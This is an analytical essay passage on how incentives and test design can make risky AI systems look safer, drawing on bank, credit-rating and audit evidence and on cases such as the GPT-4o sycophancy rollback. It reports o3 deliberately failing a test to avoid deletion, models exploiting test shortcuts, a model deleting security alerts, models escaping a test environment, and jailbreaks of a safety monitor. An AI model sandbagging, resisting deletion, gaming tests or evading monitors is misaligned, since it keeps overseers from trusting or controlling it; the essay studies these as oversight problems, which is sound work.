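Gujarat's auditors worked for outside firms, but many AI testers work for the organisation whose system they test. German banks provide evidence about that arrangement, because their own staff build the models that estimate the risk of their loans.

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a large bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages over several years.

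*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses these delays to compare different banks' estimates of the risk that the same company would default in the same year. A company might have loans from two banks, one whose estimate already determined how much capital the bank had to hold and one whose estimate did not yet count. The estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

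For loans where the estimates counted, banks predicted on average that 1.8 per cent would default in a year, but the actual rate was between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent in each year from 2008 to 2012. For loans where the estimates did not count, the predictions were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that.

The errors were also largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated default rate saves a bank much more capital on a very safe loan than on a risky one. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted a default rate of 0.06 per cent, and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent, nearly nine times as high. Among the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised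 banks did, and honest errors would not normally match the banks' incentives so closely.

Banks charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on the loans whose estimates counted and 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests they knew the first group was riskier. However, the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of their sample and had to infer those rates from other records.

Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and they discuss a more innocent way for a bank to end up lending to many companies that its model overrates. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company is likely to win its business, so this can happen without anybody changing a number. The interest rates make them doubt that this is the full explanation. Something similar could happen if an AI company tests ten versions of a system and releases the one with the best safety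 score. That version may be the safest, but its score is also more likely than the others' to have been raised by luck.

Supervisors had approved all these models but didn't prevent the understatement. They had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. The underestimates were also harder to notice because they came mainly from new loans rather than from a sudden cut in the estimates for existing ones. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

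This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the loans were not randomly assigned to the new system. But banks had to start with models that performed well and had plenty of data, so the estimates that counted should have been more accurate.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrower usually pays for them, just as Gujarat's factories paid for their audits.

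Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares two teams at one rating agency. Both assessed collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt that banks divide into slices and sell to investors. The ratings team dealt with the banks and was supposed to bring in business as well as maintain standards. The surveillance team used the same model to monitor each CDO after its sale.

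The surveillance team produced its first report on 355 CDOs within 180 days of the original rating. In 37 per cent of these cases it judged the underlying debts at least one grade worse than the ratings team had, and in 10 per cent at least one grade better. It also tended to assume a higher risk that the debts would default together. Its estimates of that risk proved the better guide, because the further the ratings team's estimate was below the surveillance team's, the further the safest-rated slices later fell.

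The surveillance team worked later, when the debts or the market might have changed, but Griffin and Tang found similar differences in CDOs whose pools were already complete and in the years before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. The surveillance team is also unlikely to have had better resources, since people in the industry generally believed that the ratings team had more staff and higher pay.

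The agency appears to have ignored its surveillance team's findings. By that team's figures, about 20 per cent of the CDOs had at least one slice that was rated AAA, the top rating, but failed the agency's own test for it. A second team with better incentives and more accurate results therefore does not help an organisation if the first team's answer stands.

The ratings team could also depart from the model. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang's study of 916 CDOs, found that the AAA slices were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the agency's model implied. Competition seems to have added to the pressure. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies raised their ratings beyond what their models supported when a competitor made more lenient assumptions.

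The two largest agencies, S&P and Moody's, later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings and renewed their commitment to quality. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines whether the agencies' behaviour improved. It uses loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, because only some downgrades raise the borrower's interest costs. Under a 2005 loan agreement, for example, the Walt Disney Company would have paid the same interest after a downgrade from A+ to A, but up to about $225,000 a year more after a downgrade to A-.

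Agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. A one-standard-deviation rise in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade in any given quarter by about 25% of its average level. The effect was stronger for potentially more profitable clients, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it weakened after the settlements. Their result supports the earlier doubts about relying on penalties that arrive years later and fall on the firm.

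One apparent remedy is to have investors pay for ratings instead of borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* also finds evidence of inflation in S&P's ratings. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, had rated lower than S&P did were riskier.

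Other comparisons make investor payment look less promising. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that borrowers pay. Neither arrangement reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This would suit investors who want high returns but face rules that make low-rated bonds costly to hold.

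These findings are compatible with the evidence that agencies favour valuable clients. Differences in skill and method can outweigh the effect of who pays. Investors also have their own preferences, as does a hospital department that tests an AI tool it asked for.

### What carries over to AI testing

The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's honesty because someone else could measure a factory's pollution again. The German banks' estimates could also be checked clearly, since a borrower either defaulted within the year or did not. Some AI risks can be checked in a similar way. If a tester reports that the hospital's assistant gave the right dose in 500 summaries, a second tester can compare those summaries with the patients' records. The second test may be fairer than a pollution back-check, because a company can keep an exact copy of the system, while a factory's emissions change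 from day to day.

But many AI risks have no agreed measurement, so two competent testers may disagree about whether a system would help someone plan a cyberattack, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A back-check can show that they disagree but not which of them understated the risk. Paying testers for agreeing with the checker would be worse in these cases, because it would encourage them to guess the checker's answer.

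Auditors can use back-checks and can also look for results clustered just below a limit, but looking for clusters requires a fixed limit and many numerical results. The Gujarat study used more than 13,000 readings from audit reports. A company that releases four systems a year and describes their risks mostly in words has no comparable data.

Another difference is that most AI testers are employees, so the same company pays their salaries however it arranges the budget. A company can't hire a randomly chosen outsider for every test as easily as Gujarat's regulator could, but it could assign testers to products at random and keep product managers out of their pay reviews. The Gujarat result makes these measures plausible, though the experiment did not test them on employees.

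Aircraft certification shows how hard an employee's position can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some engineers paid by Boeing do part of the safety certification of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some of these engineers had known important safety information but hadn't passed it on to the agency. Boeing's own staff survey had also found that some engineers felt undue pressure. Such a survey can reveal a problem, but not how many faults went unreported because of it. Nobody repeated the engineers' work to find out, as the colleges did with the pollution readings.

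The figures from Gujarat do not transfer to AI either. The old system there had very low fees and almost no checking, so there was a lot of false reporting to remove. An AI company with conscientious testers might start with far fewer false passes and gain less from reform, while one whose testers never look for the worst faults could have more false passes. Each company would have to measure its own rate to know.

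## How test design can make a risky AI system look safer

Before they have any results, AI testers decide which risks to look for, which version of the system to test, how hard to push it, how long to spend, how often to repeat the test, what result counts as dangerous and who marks the answers. A tester under pressure can choose whichever option makes the system look safer each time, usually with a respectable reason. AI testers therefore seldom need to falsify a result, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who wanted a dirty factory to pass had to write down a false reading.

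### Which risks to test for

A risk that nobody tests for cannot appear in the results. A team that is behind schedule, or worried about what it might find, tends to run the tests it already has and leave other risks for later. Other teams may do the same, because nobody can test for everything and some risks have no good test yet.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable and severe. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk also has to be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit these criteria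 and now handles through other policies.

It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable, since a limit is of little use if nobody can tell when a system has crossed it. But the requirement also gives the company fewer obligations for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. In the same revision, OpenAI moved "long-range autonomy", roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet understand the threat well enough. Ten months later, OpenAI and a watchdog group were arguing about whether a new model had this ability.

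A company can also narrow the scope of a safety rule after it sees a test result. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that xAI adopted in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on MASK. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Programmers may seldom ask the kind of question in MASK, but Gallagher, who writes from a watchdog's perspective, replies that lying is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. An exemption is more convincing when a company writes it into the rule before it has the score.

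### Which version to test

Developers keep changing a system up to its release and afterwards, so the version they test often differs slightly from the version people use. Thorough tests can take weeks, and no team can repeat them after every change. A hurried team can use this as an excuse to rely on an old report or to submit whichever version scores best.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, discloses differences between the systems tested and the one released. Two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final, representative version". The experts who attacked the model's safety monitor used it with earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI judged that the newer model could change some of the results but probably not significantly, a judgment readers can't check.

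Google was less clear about an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, the update scored 84.6 per cent on a set of reasoning puzzles in February 2026, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the watchdog suspected that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may have done all the necessary tests, but for that week the public had only the results for the older model.

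Sometimes a company submits a version of its model made for the test. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta customised the version of Llama 4 it submitted so that it would appeal to human voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the site's operator, LMArena, said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena blamed Meta's interpretation of its rules and tightened the rules. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require a company that previews a model on the site for an early ranking to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

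Testers also have to choose whether to test a system with or without its safeguards, which include training to refuse dangerous requests and often filters. Testing without safeguards measures what the system could do for someone who got past them, and testing with them measures how hard that is. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a review by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of the two. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but none with safeguards on. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and OpenAI reported both for o1.

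Readers who see only the results with safeguards cannot tell how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or found a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that defeats the safeguards. Results without safeguards don't show whether the safeguards work. A company with a dangerous model and good filters would look best reporting only the results with safeguards, while one with a weak model and poor filters would look best reporting only the results without them. A company may also leave out the results without safeguards because a version of the model that does not refuse can take extra work to prepare.

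Bowen and colleagues measured four models' chemistry knowledge separately from their compliance with dangerous requests. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Knowledge scores alone would have made those two look equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also usually refused, so it would have looked about as safe as o1 on compliance alone, but it got only 45 per cent of the harmless questions right, so a jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker more help. This was a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation, and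 the models are now old. OpenAI has since reported both kinds of result for GPT-5.3-Codex and tested the cyberattack abilities of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, without its production safeguards.

### How hard to push the system

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a system can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. A tester who hopes for a low score on a dangerous ability can use the default settings and stop early. The system then seems less capable than it would be if a determined attacker used it.

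OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that weak elicitation can understate what a model can do. Test results depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, tracks its work and retries failed steps. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long simulated cyberattacks when its harness condensed earlier work to keep important details available. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says testers should describe such a score as a lower bound.

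Testers can have honest reasons for using a small budget or a simple harness, such as saving money or comparing several models fairly. OpenAI accepts a shared simple harness for comparisons, provided the report doesn't present the result as the most that a model can do. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time and each attempt costs $5, an attacker will pay $250 on average per success, which may be cheap for the damage it does.

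Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a test of hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer, or answered only in part for safety reasons, 30 per cent of the time, which lowered its score. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 30. It scores 55 per cent if refusals count as failures and 85 per cent if they count as successes. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, its score without refusals would be about 79 per cent. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

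An AI company usually wants its model to score high on coding benchmarks and low on hacking tests, although the two need many of the same skills. It therefore has a strong incentive to find the best tools and settings for the coding benchmarks. If its testers then use a simpler set-up for the hacking tests, they can't easily blame a lack of expertise, because their colleagues already know how to get more out of the model.

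### How long to look

A team under pressure will stop testing when the schedule requires it. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o to keep to its schedule, and outside evaluators often work to a developer's deadline. A short test is most likely to miss faults that are rare or slow to appear.

The *Preparedness Framework* relies on automated tests to handle frequent releases. Every covered model undergoes these tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can then request a slower investigation by human experts. If the scores stay below their warning levels, the committee may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need further work. This saves a lot of time when a company releases many similar models, but a fault that only the experts could find will stay hidden unless someone requests their investigation.

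The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports that red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which in this exercise meant a single method that defeated the safety monitor on all six sample requests. They found six of these jailbreaks, or about one every 229 hours. If discoveries came at random at that rate, a 100-hour campaign would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding none, and the monitor might have looked unbreakable.

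Hours are a poor measure of red-teaming effort. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found jailbreaks sooner, while less skilled ones worked longer and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, working with GPT-5.3-Codex itself, developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. A company could truthfully advertise hundreds of hours of red teaming even if its testers had little chance of finding anything.

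Some abilities also take a long time to show. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. A test that ended after an hour would have recorded those tasks as failures. Misbehaviour can also be slow to appear. To evaluate a new monitoring system for a model that works for long periods, OpenAI replayed internal sessions in which the model had pursued misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend.

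### How many times to run it

AI systems can respond differently to the same prompt, so a system may fail a test on Monday and pass it on Tuesday. Suppose an unsafe system passes a noisy safety test 20 per cent of the time. If the tester runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

or about 67 per cent. With ten runs it is 89 per cent. Every run is genuine, but the report has become much more likely to contain a false pass.

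Testers can make a risky AI system look safer without meaning to. When the system fails a test, a tester who believes in the product looks for a fault in the test and may well find one, such as a crashed server or a badly worded question. The tester fixes the fault and runs the test again. Each fix may be justified, but the process still favours a pass because the tester stops looking for faults once the system passes.

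An organisation can prevent testers from rerunning a test until a system passes by fixing the number of runs and the rule for combining them beforehand. If a system has to pass at least three runs out of five, an unsafe system that passes 20 per cent of single runs gets through about 6 per cent of the time, and a safe system that passes 90 per cent of single runs gets through 99 per cent of the time. Requiring five passes out of five would stop the unsafe system almost every time, but would also reject the safe one 41 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the same flaw in the test helps the system pass every time, repeating the test will not reveal the flaw.

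GPT-5.3-Codex completed a simulated attack on a defended network, but could no longer do so after OpenAI repaired the test. In the first attempt, the model set off alarms, then found a key that the designers had left in a log by mistake. It used the key to delete the alerts and finished the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the results table lists a fail. The repair was reasonable because the designers had meant to test something else. However, real networks contain careless mistakes too, and OpenAI called the model's method "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The system card describes what happened before and after the repair, so readers who disagree with the score can take the first attempt into account.

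In tests for dangerous abilities, reporting the best of many runs is the cautious choice, because a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI ran each simulated attack 16 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded once. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each try would have a 56 per cent chance of passing that test (1 − 0.95^16). The UK institute's jailbreak had a 78 per cent success rate when allowed up to 200 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be only about 0.75 per cent, and a tester who made one attempt would have reported that the jailbreak almost never worked.

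Picking the best of several versions raises a score much as picking the best of several runs does. Suppose a company tests ten equally safe versions, and chance gives each score a standard error of 2 points. The best score will be about 3 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, where they could test many versions privately and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

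Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck mattered. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly notes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that random variation. LMArena's stronger argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually correct a lucky score. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own leaderboard and many of its critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

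Under its current rules, the site still lets companies test several versions privately, but it labels the winner's score preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including the permanent publication of every private score. New votes can correct the winner's score, but they don't show how many versions lost. The leaderboard measures what people like rather than safety, but the same problem arises when a company chooses between versions by their safety scores. Choosing the best version is a large part of what development testing is for, and it is fine as long as the company then tests that version again on new questions and reports the new result.

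### Where the limit sits

A test score has no consequences until someone decides what level is too high. Managers who expect a score of 48 may prefer a limit of 50 to one of 45, and they can usually find an expert who agrees, because nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to real danger. On one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert scored 42 per cent and the experts' consensus answers scored 54 per cent. A model that scored 48 per cent would beat the median expert but not the consensus answers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below both, so the choice of standard didn't affect its result.

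Results just under a limit deserve extra scrutiny. After its coding model exceeded the honesty limit, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which according to Gallagher scored 49 per cent against a limit of 50. One such score could easily be chance, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported a cluster of results just under the limit.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was about both what a limit meant and how to measure whether the model had reached it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework. For that level, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or undermines their controls. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that this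 would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own policy required. The group argued that this broke SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that makes large AI companies publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model did not have that autonomy.

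Each side can find support in the framework. The watchdog's reading fits the column that lists the required safeguards, which contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the column beside it, which explains the risk behind the requirement and includes the phrase "in conjunction with." A separate table of research topics also links safeguards to autonomy, by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy also reaches High in a tracked category. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

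Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to measure long-range autonomy, which it could not do well. The system card says OpenAI had no robust tests or thresholds for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. The card's cybersecurity section describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Improvement does not prove that the model had crossed a threshold, but without a stated threshold, nobody outside OpenAI could say how much improvement would have been enough.

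OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity but couldn't rule it out, so it assumed that the model was. It had no reliable test of autonomy either, but there it assumed that the model lacked the ability, which on OpenAI's reading removed the need for safeguards it did not have. The difference may be innocent, because the model had crossed all of OpenAI's warning levels in cybersecurity, while OpenAI's experts thought the indirect evidence suggested that it lacked autonomy. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI decided how to treat missing evidence before it knew the consequences of each answer.

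The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Midas Project's founder said the attacking model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). Both models came later than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

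It did raise the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The founder thought the models met this criterion on a plain reading, but admitted that the phrase was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level and promised a technical report.

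People have more reason to interpret a limit generously when crossing it has serious consequences for them. Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy could have required the company to pause development if a model reached certain thresholds before the safeguards were ready. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, but he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was that pausing alone would let less responsible developers take the lead, but the company also cited the incentive not to declare a threshold reached.

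In the model of a tester's choice, Anthropic lowered c, what a tester loses by reporting bad news. That should make honest results easier to report, but it also means that less happens when the results are bad, which suits a company that does not want to stop. In Gujarat, too, honest readings did little good where the regulator was unlikely to act on them.

### Who grades the answers

Many AI tests have no answer key, so someone has to decide whether a response was dangerous. A team that wants a good result can choose a lenient grader or demand more proof before it records a failure. Demanding more proof can also be legitimate, because borderline cases are common and false alarms waste engineers' time.

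In a second red-teaming exercise on GPT-5.3-Codex's safety monitor, participants submitted 279 reports of material they said the monitor should have blocked. OpenAI counted a report only if two experts agreed with it, which left 132. If each expert independently recognises 80 per cent of real failures, both will recognise only 64 per cent of them. Some of the 147 rejected reports may therefore have been real. However, two experts working from the same written policy would probably agree more often than this calculation assumes.

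Graders also decide which successes to disqualify. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work. The correction was sound, but a company that wanted to stay below a ten-hour limit would have more reason to look for shortcuts than one that wanted to advertise a high estimate. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain which successes they removed and how much the estimate depends on that decision.

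AI models now do some of the work of testing AI systems. GPT-5.2-thinking graded the universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's red-teaming exercise, and O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that developers used GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to help debug the tools for evaluating those same models. This saves expert time, but models can be unreliable testers. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work.

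The model under test can also distort a result by underperforming on purpose. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

These errors don't come from organisational incentives, but they have the same effect on a report, which understates the system's risk. Organisational incentives can then keep the errors in place, since a team that is pleased with a low score has little reason to check whether the AI grader missed something.

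## How findings are lost between the test and the launch decision

A test result passes through several people before it can affect a launch. Testers write it up, someone condenses the write-up for managers, and the managers choose which problems to report to the executives, who decide whether to release the system. Afterwards, someone chooses what to tell the public. A finding can be lost at any of these steps, even if the test was well designed and fairly graded.

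### From the test log to the manager's slide

Suppose the hospital tests a new version of its assistant on 1,000 patient records and finds a wrong dose in 20 of the summaries, including one where the assistant doubled a dose of blood thinner. A tester who must work with the product team again next month may report "occasional inaccuracies in medication quantities". The phrase is true, but few readers would guess that one of the inaccuracies could kill a patient. The tester may also have an honest reason for the mild wording, such as doubt about whether the fault will recur.

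A summary for managers can hide a serious problem that testing found. Suppose an AI assistant is tested on 1,000 patient records. It gets 940 right out of 950 for patients on routine medicines, but only 40 out of 50 for patients on blood thinners. If the summary gives only the average, managers see 98 per cent accuracy and don't learn that the assistant makes a mistake for one in five of the patients for whom mistakes are most dangerous. Executives who oversee dozens of systems can't read every log, so they need a summary, but one more line could show the result for the worst group next to the average.

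Even if the summary includes the fault, someone still has to take charge of it. The pharmacist may assume that the supplier will fix it, the supplier's engineers may assume that doctors will check each dose, and the head of the department may assume that the safety committee is handling it. They all know about the fault, but none of them has the job of stopping the launch because of it. The medical director may already have announced a launch date, in which case people at the final meeting discuss how to launch rather than whether to. The hospital's lawyers may also want the fault left out of the report to protect patients' privacy or because a court could read it.

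Small chances of losing a concern at each step add up. If a concern has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of four steps (write-up, summary, escalation and decision), it has only a 41 per cent chance of getting through all four (0.8^4). Real concerns vary widely in how likely they are to get through. A failure that anyone can see in a screenshot may pass every step, while a tester's vague unease may be dropped at the first.

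### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt vaguely uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the fault got through the company's own review.

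OpenAI reviewed each update in several ways. Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Experienced staff talked to the model, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with reactions to the old one.

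The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process, which could have stopped the launch, included no test for sycophancy.

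OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision-makers therefore knew about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the user data. A more specific report might have had more influence, because a conversation in which the model congratulates a patient on giving up a prescribed medicine is harder to dismiss than a tester's comment that the model feels off.

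The user trial was also weaker evidence than it appeared. In the update, OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it, and the good result was little evidence of whether the model had become sycophantic.

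OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and the longer account on 2 May.

The company promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known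 limitations.

Giving testers' impressions more weight can hold up harmless updates. Suppose eight testers try each update and each has a 10 per cent chance of disliking a harmless one. If any objection could block a launch, the company would block 57 per cent of its harmless updates (1 − 0.9^8). If it routinely overruled objections, it would have the same problem OpenAI started with. A more workable rule is to require someone to investigate each objection and write down what they found before the launch goes ahead.

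Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, a policy brief, contrasts the missing sycophancy test with OpenAI's public promises of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the company released the update prematurely. OpenAI has acknowledged that the test was missing. Companies seldom invent embarrassing details about themselves, so its story of the overruled testers is probably true as well. But OpenAI did not publish what the testers wrote, how many of them objected, who made the decision or whether a deadline influenced it. Its account shows that it chose good numbers over a warning, but not whether anyone had a personal reason to prefer the numbers.

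### GPT-4o's week of testing in 2024

A year earlier, OpenAI had tested the original GPT-4o under a new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company squeezed these tests into one week to meet a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

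OpenAI did not deny that the tests took a week. A representative of the team that ran them said a week was enough to complete them, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for staff. Held also said OpenAI had withheld some audio and visual features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

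Lawsuits filed in 2026 go further. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o needed months of testing and got a week because OpenAI wanted to launch one day before Google announced a rival model. It also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed for Michael Lines, a ChatGPT user who attempted suicide in March 2025, makes the same allegations. Neither complaint names a source for the claim that Altman overruled the staff. The Florida Attorney General makes every allegation except those about public statements "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without first-hand knowledge.

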